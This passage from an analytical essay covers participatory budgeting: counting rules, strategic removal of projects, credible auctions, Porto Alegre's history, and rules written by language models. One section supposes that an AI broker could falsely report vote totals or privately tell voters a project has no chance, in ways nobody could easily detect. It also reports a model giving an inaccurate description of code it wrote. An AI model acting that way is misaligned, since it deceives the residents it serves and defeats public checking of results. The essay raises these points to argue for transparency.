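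Adding a project can have the same effect. Suppose the broker leaves N2 in place and admits N3, a northern bench that costs 5. All five northerners and one southerner approve it. The rule funds N3 first and then N1, which leaves 40, enough for S1 but not for N2. The North loses N2, worth 45, because the ballot included a bench that every northerner liked.

Many real votes are this sensitive. *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* examines 543 votes and calculates how many rivals would have to be removed for each losing project to win. Under the greedy rule, removing at most three is enough for more than 47% of losing projects, and for most of those, removing one is enough. In a 2019 vote in Warsaw's Ursynów district, one losing project had almost no chance unless a particular rival dropped out. The method of equal shares, a proportional rule, funds S1 whether or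 not N2 is on the ballot, but across the real votes, 40% of the projects that lose under it would win if at most three rivals were removed.

Finding the right projects to strike is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, but under the greedy rule the difficult cases involve enormous prices. With the prices in the real votes, a program found the best deletions for every losing project in less than 51 minutes. Schierreich and Sornat (2026), in *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules*, add that a program can try every combination when only a few projects need to go. They want to help cities explain to proposers why their projects lost, but a dishonest broker could use the same calculation to decide which project to declare ineligible.

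However, the calculations rely on completed ballots and assume that people would approve the same remaining projects if the list changed. A broker who removes projects before the vote has to predict the ballots, and AI makes this easier. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) uses past votes and proposal text to estimate how many votes each project will receive. It aims to help cities decide which proposals to examine first, because a naive shortlist by a language model may miss the most popular ones.

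Some filtering is unavoidable. *Shortlisting* (Elkind, Han and Xia, 2026) reports that Cambridge, Massachusetts, receives over 1,000 proposals in each cycle, and that volunteers spend four months working with residents and officials to reduce them to about 20. A shortlist made with good intentions can still lead to an unfair result. In one of the paper's examples, four people each have a different favourite among projects A to D, and all four have E as their second choice. There is money for two projects and room for four on the shortlist. A shortlist of A, B, C and D includes everyone's favourite, but if A and B then win, the other two people get neither of their top two choices, although they make up half the group and would both have been happy to spend half the money on E.

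### Telling each participant something different

A broker can misreport what people said without changing the ballot. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an auctioneer who speaks to each bidder separately and can break the rules in any way that no single bidder can detect.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are 100 and 80, the price should be 80. But the auctioneer can charge 99 and the winner can't tell, because 99 would have been the right price if someone else had bid 99. Akbarpour and Li call this an innocent explanation. A deviation from the rules is safe if everything each participant sees always has an innocent explanation, and a mechanism is credible if the broker does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting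 elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" considers auctions that maximise expected revenue and charge only the winner, with bidders whose private values are independent and follow the same distribution. It shows that such an auction can be any two of single-round, strategyproof (bidders do best by bidding their true values) and credible (the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules undetected), but not all three. A second-price auction isn't credible because the auctioneer can overstate the second-highest bid. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so the auctioneer has nothing to misstate, but bidders gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, is strategyproof and credible but takes many rounds. The auctioneer could invent rival bids to raise the price,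 but the last real bidder might then drop out.

The same problem arises with public goods. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li 2018), an earlier version of the paper, considers a planner who wants to make the efficient choice but also benefits slightly from higher payments. It shows that, under mild conditions, no single-round procedure is strategyproof, efficient and credible. The Clarke tax illustrates why. In the earlier example, Ines gained 25 from a project that cost Jonas and Karim a net 10, so she paid a tax of 10. A broker who speaks to each of them privately can tell her that the others lost 20 and charge her 20. Ines can't tell that anything is wrong, because 20 would have been the correct tax if Karim had placed no value on the project. Jonas and Karim see the project go ahead and pay no tax, as they expected. Akbarpour and Li found a credible procedure with several rounds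 for two people, but left open whether one exists for three or more.

An AI system that collects people's wishes in thousands of private conversations could also misreport them without being detected. Suppose the nine residents each tell the system which projects they approve, and it publishes only the totals. If it reports three votes for N2 instead of five, the greedy rule funds N1 and S1. Each northerner knows that they approved N2 but can assume that two neighbours did not. At least four of them would have to tell each other how they voted to expose the false count. If 5,000 people in a city approve a project and the system reports 4,900, at least 4,901 of them would have to reveal their votes. The system could also influence the votes themselves, for instance by telling each northerner in private that N2 has no chance.

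The trilemma doesn't apply to participatory budgeting, because it concerns revenue and residents normally pay nothing. Using an AI system may also remove the incentive to cheat. The economist William Vickrey suggested having a third party with no stake in the result run auctions. Akbarpour and Li reply that running an auction takes effort, and that the usual reward, a commission, gives the third party a stake. Software has the advantage of not needing a commission, but its supplier's interests or bias from its training could still affect the result.

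Cities can also publish much more than an auctioneer usually does. They normally announce the funded projects, and they could publish anonymous ballots so that anyone can repeat the count. Akbarpour and Li note that the problem would disappear if all bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment. But conversations are harder to check than ballots. If the only promise is that an AI system will take everyone's views into account, almost any result has an innocent explanation, because there is no exact rule to break.

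### Human organisers have the same powers

Officials, volunteers and auctioneers did all of this long before language models existed, so it would be unfair to compare an AI broker with a perfectly neutral human. Elkind and colleagues argue that a well-documented shortlisting method based on machine learning may be more transparent than current practice, which is often informal. This is plausible, because a city can rerun a fixed program with the district names swapped and see whether the shortlist changes. It can't run the same test on a committee, whose members would remember the proposals.

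No official has time to talk privately with every voter and work out which argument or piece of news would change each person's ballot, but software could do this for a whole city. Methods that once worked only in a small committee could therefore affect a large public vote.

Software is also more consistent, so it is more likely to treat similar proposals alike, but also to repeat any bias it has. Suppose a hundred towns each have a clerk who is equally likely to favour playgrounds or cycle lanes. If the clerks' leanings are independent, about fifty towns will lean each way, and it would be unusual for more than sixty to lean the same way. If the towns all buy the same model and it favours playgrounds, all hundred will lean towards playgrounds.

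A single supplier also concentrates control, because someone who can alter the shared model can affect all hundred towns with one update, while a corrupt clerk can affect only one. The supplier could correct a known fault just as quickly, but the fault might be hard to find. Each town's shortlist could look reasonable on its own, and the pattern would show up only if somebody compared many towns.

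## Porto Alegre and the cities that followed it

Participatory budgeting began with a human broker that openly took sides. The Workers' Party, a left-wing party with roots in Brazil's unions and social movements, took over Porto Alegre's government in 1989 and promised to put the poor first. In 1991 about a fifth of the city's families lived in informal settlements, where sewers and paved streets were scarce. Local politicians had usually brought services to such places through private deals with neighbourhood leaders, who delivered votes in return. The new government instead let residents decide at public assemblies what the city should build. Poor districts gained a great deal from this for about fifteen years, but much less after a change of government in 2004, although the assemblies kept meeting.

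### From the assembly to the investment plan

*Porto Alegre* (Abers, Brandão and colleagues, 2018) describes a yearly cycle in 16 regions, later 17. Neighbourhood assemblies first listed the works they wanted. At larger regional assemblies, the government reported on the previous year and residents elected delegates. The delegates met for several months and merged the neighbourhoods' requests into one ordered list for each type of work, such as paving, sanitation or health care. From 1994, thematic forums ran alongside the regional ones and discussed larger spending on matters such as transport and education.

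Each regional and thematic assembly also elected two members to a Municipal Budget Council, made up only of residents' representatives. The council approved how investment money would be divided among city departments and the criteria for dividing it among regions, then worked through the regions' lists in order. According to *A Time of Closure?* (2014), this took about three months of weekly meetings with officials. The city published the result as an Investment Plan that named each project, its cost and the department responsible.

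The number of delegates depended on how many people came to the assembly, so neighbourhoods with higher turnout gained influence. This gave residents a reason to organise, and the number of neighbourhood associations rose from 300 in 1988 to 600 in 2000, but the rule also favoured people with free evenings. Delegates from different neighbourhoods often fought over whose street came first, and the council sensibly proposed that each forum agree on its criteria before looking at any proposal.

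### How the formula divided the money

The formula gave each region points for its population, its lack of the service and how high its residents had ranked that service. Suppose the city has 90 to spend on paving in two regions. The North has 50,000 people, mostly on paved streets, and ranks paving third among its priorities. The South has 40,000 people, mostly on dirt roads, and ranks paving first. The scores and weights below are invented for illustration.

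| Criterion | Weight | North's score | North's points | South's score | South's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Lack of paving | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Rank given to paving | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | | 9 | | 18 |
| Share of the 90 | | | 30 | | 60 |

The South receives twice as much as the North, whereas dividing the money by population alone would give the South 40 and the North 50. If the first two streets on the South's list cost 35 and 25, the city paves both and leaves the third for another year.

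The formula isn't strategyproof. If the North falsely ranks paving first, its total rises to 13 points and its share to about 38. It then loses points for the service it wants most, but that may be a good trade if the city has little money for that service.

Residents could follow this arithmetic and argue about the weights, but checking the scores was harder. Sérgio Baierle, an activist at a local non-governmental organisation, complained in 2001 that after more than a decade the public still had no detailed region-by-region map of needs. In the example, if a city office lowered the South's score for lack of paving from 4 to 3, the South would lose 2.4, and a resident without such a map would struggle to prove the score wrong.

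### Where officials kept their discretion

In 1990 the mayor moved control of the budget into his own planning office, GAPLAN, which dealt with the departments on the residents' behalf. City staff supplied technical information and judged whether projects were feasible. Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, notes that in Brazilian cities generally, officials could also propose their own projects, which they then discussed with the residents' council. Drawing on the case studies, she warns that cities should publish their technical criteria and open them to debate, because "technical" analysis can otherwise distort what voters asked for. Residents have no easy way to check, for example, whether an engineer is right that a hillside is too steep for a sewer.

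The mayor's power over the total mattered more than any of this. At first, residents discussed only what was left after salaries and running costs. Abers and colleagues cite figures showing that the city reserved about 15% of its budget for the process from 1991 to 1994 and mostly 8 or 9% from 1995 to 2000. *A Time of Closure?* applies a World Bank estimate that residents decided close to half of investment, and gets a lower figure for 1993 to 1995 of about 7% of total spending, or R$33 million a year.

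The Investment Plan did not bind anyone either. Brazilian law lets a mayor leave budgeted money unspent, veto individual amendments and ignore those that pass, while the elected city council cannot raise the total. In the paving example, if the mayor halves the fund, the South loses 30, more than ten times what it lost from the altered score, even though the formula still gives it exactly two thirds of the fund.

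This power helped the process at first. Because the mayor could direct the departments, the Workers' Party could make them build what the assemblies had chosen. A study by CIDADE, a local organisation that monitored the process, found that the city completed an average of 97% of the projects each year from 1992 to 1999.

### Who came, and what the city built

Attendance grew once people saw results. By a conservative count, 628 people attended the regional assemblies in 1990 and 11,726 attended them in 1999, when the thematic assemblies brought the total to at least 14,776. Gonçalves reports more than 20,000 a year around 2000. Even 20,000 people were about 1.5% of the city's 1.36 million, so the assemblies could represent the city only if attendees wanted roughly what other residents wanted.

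Participants in Porto Alegre's participatory budgeting were poorer than the average resident. In 1998, 30.3% earned less than twice the minimum wage, compared with 11.4% of the city's population. A 1995 study found that 26.6% were non-white, compared with 15% of residents. The very poorest came less often, probably because they lacked time and information, and the people elected to the budget council typically had more education or income than the average resident. Women attended in roughly equal numbers but won fewer of the elected places in the early years. After 2003, the rules required half of the candidates to be women.

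The city built a lot. Abers and colleagues report that the share of households with sewer connections rose from 46% in 1989 to 85% in 2002. Gonçalves cites a World Bank note with the same percentages for the population served, but dates the rise to 1989–96, which would make it almost twice as fast. According to the note, access to water also rose from 80% to 98% of households in those years. Between 1989 and 1996 the city laid 900 km of sewers and storm drains, compared with 1,100 km under all previous governments combined. From 1992 to 2000 it spent more per person in the poorest regions.

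These figures come from one city in unusual years. Brazil's 1988 constitution had increased the money that cities received from the federal and state governments, and Porto Alegre was also collecting its own taxes more effectively. A conventional government with the same income might have laid a similar amount of pipe, though probably in different places.

### Comparing Brazilian cities

Other cities give some idea of what would have happened without the assemblies. Gonçalves followed 3,650 areas, most of them a single municipality, from 1990 to 2004. Of these, 228 used participatory budgeting at some point. She compared how each area changed over time, after removing nationwide changes and state-specific trends and adjusting for the mayor's party and the size of the budget. She then repeated the analysis with narrower comparison groups.

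| Areas compared | Number of areas | Change in share of budget spent on health and sanitation | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,650 | +3.3 percentage points | −2 |
| Adopters and areas with similar incomes | 453 | +2.0 percentage points | −1 |
| Adopters only, before and after adoption | 228 | +1.2 percentage points | −1 |

Health and sanitation made up about 11% of the average budget in 1990, so even the smallest of these increases is substantial. Total spending per person did not change, so adopters moved money from other purposes, mainly housing and urban works. Residents in the assemblies regularly ranked sanitation near the top of their priorities. Each extra Brazilian real spent on health and sanitation was associated with a larger fall in infant deaths in adopting areas than elsewhere, perhaps because residents watched the work more closely.

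However, the spending effect shrinks by almost two thirds as the comparison gets stricter. Adopters were already richer, more urban and better educated, which probably explains part of the first estimate. The two smaller mortality estimates are also weak, reaching statistical significance only at the lenient 10% level.

In *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, Touchton and Wampler (2014) studied the 253 Brazilian cities with at least 100,000 people from 1989 to 2008. They matched observations of cities that used participatory budgeting with observations of cities that didn't but had similar population, wealth, politics and location. Adoption was associated with 6% more spending on health and sanitation, 8% more civil society organisations and 11% lower infant mortality. The differences grew with time. Cities that had used the process for at least eight years spent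 an estimated 23% more than cities without it, while those that had used it for less than four years showed no significant difference in spending.

Touchton and Wampler take this as a sign that the process slowly changes how a city is governed, which is plausible. But *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* finds that participatory budgeting tends to last where the same political forces stay in power, the budget per person is higher and the city invests more. A city with those advantages might well have reduced infant deaths anyway. Touchton and Wampler control for the size of the budget and the mayor's party, but not for the amount invested or political continuity.

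Earlier work was less encouraging. Boulding and Wampler, using data from 1991 to 2000, found small reductions in the worst poverty but no dramatic improvement in well-being. The World Bank's 2008 study also compared municipalities, but Touchton and Wampler object that its models left out each city's size, region and level of development, as well as the influence of the Workers' Party, which may explain why some cities adopted the process. A research paper with almost the same title as the Bank's report, *Toward a more inclusive and effective participatory budget in Porto Alegre* (2008), set out to test whether people pay local taxes more willingly when they help decide how the city spends them.

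Comparisons like these can't fully separate the effects of participatory budgeting from those of the mayors who chose it. Matching accounts for differences between cities that researchers can measure, and Gonçalves's method also accounts for lasting differences that they can't. Neither accounts for a change that coincides with participatory budgeting, such as the arrival of a new mayor who would have built sewers without any assemblies. The evidence favours a moderate effect on spending and a less certain one on infant deaths.

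It is even harder to tell which part of the process produced the results. Gonçalves knew only whether a municipality reported using participatory budgeting, and had no data on its formula, its share of the budget or how it elected delegates. A city that hopes to replace the meetings with software therefore can't learn from her study whether a fair formula would achieve the same without crowded assemblies and delegates who check on the builders.

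### Did the party use the process to win votes?

The opposition in Porto Alegre called participatory budgeting "a Workers' Party thing", with some reason. Touchton and Wampler write that the party adopted it partly to give its existing supporters a role and to win over the poor, who were not yet part of its base. The party then won the next three mayoral elections. In a 2002 survey, people at the assemblies identified with the party's ideas more than the average resident did.

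The process also weakened the party's rivals. Members of the elected city council were used to claiming credit for works in their districts. Once thousands of residents had ranked those works in public, a councillor who amended the budget risked losing their votes, and activists brought residents to council sessions to make that risk clear. One opposition councillor, Airto Ferronato, admitted that the council would have changed almost everything in the budget if a handful of experts had drawn it up. Gonçalves therefore suggests that mayors can use participatory budgeting to increase their own power over decisions.

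Defenders can answer that parties are supposed to win votes by giving people what they ask for. *A Time of Closure?* also cites surveys in which Porto Alegre's participants were a broad group who did not necessarily identify with the party. By contrast, most participants in Betim and João Monlevade, two other Brazilian municipalities, were party members or sympathisers, and the opposition shut the process down after winning office.

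The spending figures don't settle the dispute, because the money went to the poorest regions and those were also where the party wanted new voters. A better test would compare equally poor regions that voted differently. If the money followed the formula, they should have received similar amounts.

The formula did limit how far the party could favour its friends. To reward a loyal neighbourhood, a mayor had to get its project up a public list against competition from delegates who wanted the money for their own neighbourhoods. Residents also won arguments with the government. When it planned a large ring road, the Terceira Perimetral, participants decided that the city would have to fund it with outside money so that it wouldn't compete with their own projects, and the city took a loan from the Inter-American Development Bank. Porto Alegre's broker wasn't neutral in the everyday sense, since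 it had a large stake in the result, but it came fairly close to Buterin's standard of credible neutrality in how it divided the money among regions.

### The assemblies continued but the building slowed

José Fogaça, the candidate of a centre-right coalition, won the 2004 mayoral election after promising to keep participatory budgeting. He kept it, and the poor continued to attend. But *A Time of Closure?* reports that the city completed an average of only 43% of the projects from 2005 to 2010. Abers and colleagues found that the city had finished 82% of the projects planned for 1994–2004 by the end of 2004, but only 42% of those planned for 2005–16 by early 2017.

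Lack of money explains part of this. Federal transfers had fallen, and completion had already dropped to 77% in the Workers' Party's last term. The new government also inherited unpaid loans. But it chose to build up a surplus, and it spent only R$109 million of the R$338 million budgeted for investment in 2005 and R$121 million of the R$257 million budgeted in 2006. In 2005 it also spent seven times the budgeted amount on publicity.

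Fogaça also moved management of the process out of the mayor's central office and split it among three agencies, which coordinated badly. He promoted a rival programme in which businesses and community groups would help pay for and carry out services. Its chief architect, Cézar Busatto, described it as a forum for implementation, without voting or delegates. Supporters argued that it brought in resources the city didn't have. Critics replied that residents were now doing the city's work without deciding what that work should be.

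Residents noticed quickly, and in 2005 leaders of the process published open letters accusing the government of submitting a preliminary Investment Plan for 2006 that ignored the assemblies' rankings. They could be this precise because the rankings were public, but they couldn't stop the government because the law left the decision with the mayor, whose allies had a majority in the city council. A computer that applied the formula perfectly would have made no difference. Publishing a formula lets people detect a departure from it, but to stop one they need some further power, such as a legal right or a credible threat at the next election.

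The next mayor, José Fortunati, tried to fix the problem with a law that required the city council to approve the list of investments item by item. The law did not noticeably speed up the projects, and Abers and colleagues think it may have made the residents' council more dependent on the politicians it was supposed to bypass. The political scientist Leonardo Avritzer prefers the model of São Paulo's health councils, where fewer people take part but the law gives their representatives a share in decisions and sets penalties for governments that refuse to cooperate.

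By then, much larger sums were going elsewhere. Porto Alegre's 2013 budget included a federal loan of R$403 million to prepare for hosting matches in the 2014 football World Cup, compared with R$174 million in that year's Investment Plan. It also became harder to find out which projects the city had carried out, because an online tracking system started by the Workers' Party fell into neglect. In March 2017 a new mayor suspended the process for two years.

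Participatory budgeting has since returned on a small scale. The 2025 budget bill of the Prefeitura de Porto Alegre, the city government, set aside R$20 million for residents' demands, the fourth year in a row with such a reserve. The city expected more than R$8 billion from taxes and transfers under the same bill, so the reserve was less than 0.25% of its income. In the early 1990s, the process covered 15% of the budget. In the Prefeitura's four-year plan, *Plano Plurianual (PPA) 2026-2029*, Mayor Sebastião Melo promises to keep listening to residents through participatory budgeting "and other channels". The city's budget has kept growing, and Correio do Povo's *Ao vivo* (2026) puts the proposal for 2027 at R$14.22 billion.

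### Smaller sums, online votes and less discussion

Participatory budgeting spread even as Porto Alegre's own process declined. Gonçalves counts 12 Brazilian municipalities using it in 1989–92 and 169 in 2001–04, when those municipalities were home to 27% of the population. By the mid-1990s, only about half of the adopters had Workers' Party mayors. About 2,700 governments around the world had tried it in some form by 2013, and by 2024 there were more than 11,500 local processes.

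Most of the cities that followed Porto Alegre let residents vote on spending but gave them control of a smaller share of the budget. Czech municipalities, for example, devoted about 0.6% of their spending to participatory budgeting in 2018. Paris set aside a much larger sum, about €75 million, in 2023. A small fund carries less political risk for a mayor, but it also gives residents less reason to attend meetings.

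Online voting made it easier to take part. The Brazilian city of Ipatinga introduced it in 2001, and Rio Grande do Sul, the state whose capital is Porto Alegre, followed in 2003. In the state's process, it raised turnout by 8.2%. Online voters were more likely than in-person voters to be young, male, wealthy and well educated, but their choices did not differ systematically. This suggests that, in Rio Grande do Sul at least, the different mix of voters did not skew the results. It does not show whether people's preferences change when they can vote without hearing why another neighbourhood needs a sewer.

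Rio Grande do Sul's current process combines assemblies with online participation. In 2026 residents could help decide how to spend R$60 million of the state budget. According to *Consulta Popular 2026/2027* (2026), anyone could submit a proposal on a website between 13 April and 17 May, and three rounds of assemblies took place between April and early July. Only proposals that met set criteria in a technical review were eligible. The vote ran from 20 to 26 July. People could vote through a website or WhatsApp, according to Correio do Povo's *Consulta Popular 2026 abre votação na segunda-feira; saiba como participar* (2026).

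A resident who votes by phone in that week sees only the proposals that survived the review. Porto Alegre's delegates also depended on officials' technical judgments, but they spent months with the same proposals and could press the officials for reasons. Someone choosing from a finished list has little chance to question officials, or even to learn that a proposal was removed. Staff vetting therefore deserves more scrutiny in the newer processes, especially where only a small fraction of proposals reach the ballot, as in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

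The move from assemblies to ballots also makes the counting rule more important. Delegates in Porto Alegre could notice that one neighbourhood had received nothing and move its street project up the list. A city that simply counts votes can make that adjustment only through its counting rule.

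## Two ways of counting the same city ballots

The method of equal shares can protect smaller neighbourhoods because each voter's part of the budget pays only for projects that voter approved. Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland both used it in 2023. In each place it funded more projects, and spread them more widely, than the greedy rule would have with the same ballots. But organisers have to settle details that most voters will never notice, and these can change which projects win.

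### Giving each resident 10 to spend

In the example, the nine residents split a budget of 90 equally, so each holds 10. The rule selects the project with the lowest cost per supporter, among those its supporters can afford. N1 and N2 tie because each would cost the same five northerners 9 per person, and a fixed order puts N1 first.

| Project | Supporters | Cost per supporter | Money each supporter has left | Result |
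|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 5 | 9 | 10 | funded |
| N2 | 5 | 9 | 1 | not affordable |
| S1 | 4 | 10 | 10 | funded |

The two winners cost 85 in total. The North can win twice under the greedy rule but not here, because its residents spend nearly all their money on the first project.

This version counts every funded project as one unit of benefit to each supporter. In *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) use a version that measures benefit in money, which in effect gives priority to the project with the most supporters who can pay. The two versions give the same result on these ballots. In both, a supporter who is short of money pays whatever they have left and the others cover the rest.

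### Leftover money and hidden approvals

Suppose the broker estimates the cost of S1 at 41 instead of 40. The four southerners hold 40 between them, so they can't buy it. N1 still wins, and 45 is left over. If the broker spends that by the greedy rule, it funds N2, which has the most votes of the remaining projects and costs exactly 45, so the South again gets nothing.

Equal shares normally leaves money unspent. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* reports that the simplest version spends only about 70% of the budget, so cities add a completion step. According to *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025), this step usually gives voters a virtual budget larger than the real one, set so that more of the money is spent without exceeding the true limit. In the example, raising each resident's share from 10 to 10.25 lets the South buy S1 for 41. This brings total spending to 86, and the northerners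 still can't afford N2 because they would need 18 each to buy both of their projects. The choice of completion step therefore decides whether the South gets anything. An online calculator for the method, *Method of Equal Shares* (2023), has separate settings for completion, tie-breaking and an optional comparison step.

A resident can also gain by hiding an approval. At the original prices, if one northerner likes S1 as well as N1 and N2 and says so, S1 has five supporters and costs each of them only 8, so the rule funds it first. That northerner then has 2 left and the other four have 10 each, for a total of 42, which isn't enough for N1. Without a completion step, the rule funds S1 alone. If the resident hides their approval of S1, the southerners pay for it themselves, the northerners buy N1, and the resident gets two projects instead of one.

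In this example, either kind of completion would remove the temptation, because an honest vote leaves 50 unspent, enough to fund N1, which costs 45. But no completion step can do this in every case, since Peters proved that proportional rules generally leave some voters with a reason to hide approvals.

Organised groups can exploit this too. Boehmer and colleagues studied 551 real votes under a version of equal shares with its own completion step. Of the 3,639 losing projects, 1,605 could have won if some or all of their supporters had approved nothing else. A campaigner could try this without calculating anything, by asking supporters to vote for a single project. But the tactic can backfire, because dropping approvals changes the whole count and sometimes helps a rival.

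Strict equality between voters can also hurt a large majority. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) discusses the district of Helenka, where equal shares would have left 97% of voters with no project. As a simplified example, suppose 100 voters split a budget of 100 equally, and 97 of them want a project that costs 98 while the other three want one that costs 3. The 97 are 1 short, so only the three can buy their project. That leaves 97 in the budget, which is still too little for the large project. The greedy rule would have funded the large project, which is the better result.

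### Wieliczka's million złoty

In April 2023, Wieliczka let residents divide 1 million złoty, about €220,000, among environmental projects. According to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), 6,586 people voted on 64 projects. An equal share was about 151 złoty per voter. The completion step raised this to 313 złoty, as if the city had more than 2 million to spend, but the winning projects actually cost 995,079 złoty.

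| | Equal shares | Greedy rule, same ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters with none of their chosen projects funded | 18% | 28% |
| Funded projects per voter, among those they chose | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Greatest distance from a resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

The greedy rule would have left the southern part of the municipality without a project. It would have funded four projects that lost under equal shares, where the money went to eleven others instead.

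The team that made this comparison included Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, who developed the method. The ballots are public, so others can check the arithmetic, but the measures in the table favour a rule that funds many small projects. In a simulation of votes in Warsaw, *Higher and more equal voter satisfaction* found that equal shares funded more of the average voter's chosen projects but spent slightly less money on them. Both comparisons assume that residents would have cast the same ballots under either rule.

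The method makes it harder to explain why a project lost. Project 21, a nature trail priced at 100,000 złoty, had 496 supporters. They started with more than enough virtual money to fund it, but after they had paid for more popular projects, only 93,900 złoty was left. Boehmer and colleagues estimate that it would have won if a small share of its supporters, under 10%, had approved nothing else. About half of all voters chose just one project, but the ballots don't show whether they did so tactically or because they cared about no other project.

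Project 16, an outdoor classroom priced at 50,000 złoty, fell short by 2 złoty of virtual money. A discount of 2 złoty might not have been enough to get it funded, because the real budget had only 4,921 złoty left and funding the classroom would have meant dropping something else. The city would have to rerun the whole count to predict the effect of a lower price.

### Aarau's 50,000 francs

Aarau's first participatory budget was much smaller, at 50,000 Swiss francs. Residents submitted 161 ideas, and a project team put 33 of them to an online vote in June 2023. Each voter divided 10 points among at least three projects. Pournaras (2025) explains in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that the minimum of three was meant to stop people from putting all their points on one favourite.

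Equal shares chose 17 projects, while the greedy rule would have chosen seven, at a higher average cost, according to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023). The 17 winners came from every district. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that the greedy rule would have funded only city-wide projects and projects in the central district.

The city's own evaluation is more mixed. Odermatt, Good and Najdl (2025) report in *Stadtidee* that about 1,700 people voted, against a target of 5,000. Anyone with a valid Swiss social security number could vote, and roughly a fifth of the voters lived outside Aarau. Equal shares gives each voter the same amount of virtual money, so these nonresidents controlled about a fifth of it. Someone still has to decide who is eligible to vote, since the method doesn't determine that.

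By the end of 2024, proposers had completed nine of the projects and needed more time for five. They had abandoned the other three, which had won 8,600 francs in total, because of practical obstacles such as a lack of suitable land. All three had passed the city's feasibility check before the vote.

Odermatt and colleagues also found the method hard to explain. This counts against it by Buterin's standard of credible neutrality, since people are less likely to trust a count they can't follow. Still, survey respondents moderately supported using equal shares again, with an average score of 6.49 out of 10. Pournaras, who worked on the Aarau research, reports that even voters whose projects lost preferred the method and considered it fairer.

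### How the ballot changes the winner

The form of the ballot affects what voters can express. On a k-approval ballot, they choose up to k projects, whatever the cost. On a knapsack ballot, they choose any number of projects whose total cost fits the budget. Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues found in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2019) that knapsack ballots favour cheaper projects.

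Suppose nine residents have a budget of 90. A swimming pool costs 80, and a bench, a mural and a garden cost 30 each. Everyone likes the pool more than any one small project, but would rather have all three small projects than the pool. Among the small projects, three residents like the bench best, three the mural and three the garden.

If each resident may approve two projects, all nine approve the pool and their favourite small project. The pool gets nine votes, the small projects get three each, and the greedy rule funds the pool alone. If the same residents, with the same wishes and counting rule, use a knapsack ballot instead, they can't combine the pool with anything else, so all nine choose the three small projects, and those win.

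Both ballots influence how much weight voters give to price. The first lets them ignore that the pool uses up nearly all the money, while the second makes them consider the trade-off but requires more work. A broker with a rough estimate of what residents want could choose the format that favors its preferred project.

### Rules written by a language model

Researchers have traditionally designed counting rules by hand. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) presents LLMRule, a system in which a language model designs them. The model writes a short program that scores each project by its cost and votes. The city then funds projects in order of score until no remaining project fits the budget.

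LLMRule keeps a population of 20 such programs. In each round, it shows the model some of the better ones and asks it to write a modified version or take a completely different approach. It tests the new programs on real votes and keeps the best 20 of the old and new programs combined. If progress stalls, the model also writes new instructions for itself. The experiments ran for up to 20 rounds with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well behind the best models.

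A program's grade is the total benefit it achieves, as a share of the highest possible total, minus 1 if its fairness score falls below a threshold. To measure fairness, Thach and colleagues look for groups of voters who all approve the same set of projects and whose share of the budget could pay for that set. For each group, they take the benefit that the actual result gives the member who gains least and divide it by the benefit the set would have provided, capping the ratio at 1. The fairness score is the average of these ratios.

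In the example of the nine residents, the northerners could afford N1 or N2, and the southerners could afford S1. Funding N1 and N2 scores 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.67, while funding N1 and S1 scores a perfect 1. But if S1 costs 41, the South can no longer afford it and is left out of the calculation. Funding N1 and N2 then also scores 1, although the South still gets nothing.

The data came from 617 votes in the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, each with 3 to 25 projects. LLMRule developed its programs on votes with fewer than 1,000 participants. The table shows how the rules performed on 225 larger votes with approval ballots. It measures a voter's benefit first by the money spent on projects the voter approved, then by how many of those projects were funded. The equal shares rows use a completion step, and both equal shares and LLMRule have a separate version for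 each measure.

| Measure of benefit | Rule | Share of highest possible total | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Greedy | 97.1% | 0.686 |
| Money | Equal shares | 79.7% | 0.927 |
| Money | LLMRule | 81.4% | 0.901 |
| Number of projects | Greedy | 98.4% | 0.967 |
| Number of projects | Equal shares | 98.4% | 0.964 |
| Number of projects | LLMRule | 98.6% | 0.941 |

LLMRule achieves slightly more total benefit than equal shares on both measures but is somewhat less fair. The choice of measure matters more than this difference. The greedy rule looks far less fair than equal shares when benefit is measured in money, but it looks equally fair and does just as well on total benefit when every project counts the same. These are averages, and the greedy rule can still exclude many people in a particular city, as Wieliczka's ballots show.

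Good averages don't guarantee a proportional result in any one vote either. One of the programs scores each project by dividing the square root of its share of voters by 1 plus the share of the budget it would cost. With the nine residents, N1 and N2 score 0.497 and S1 scores 0.462, so the North gets both of its projects. S1 would have to cost less than 31 to come first, although the South's proportional share of the budget is 40. Thach and colleagues leave rules with provable fairness guarantees to future work.

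Residents could at least check that formula with a calculator. The model's explanations are less reliable. It described one program, written for ballots on which voters distribute points, as guaranteeing a place for the N projects that voters value most. In the code, N is the number of voters, which far exceeds the number of projects, so the step that supposedly provides this guarantee applies to every project. That step only raises negative scores to zero, which doesn't guarantee any project a place. A city that published the description without checking the code would misinform its residents.

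### Who chooses the objective?

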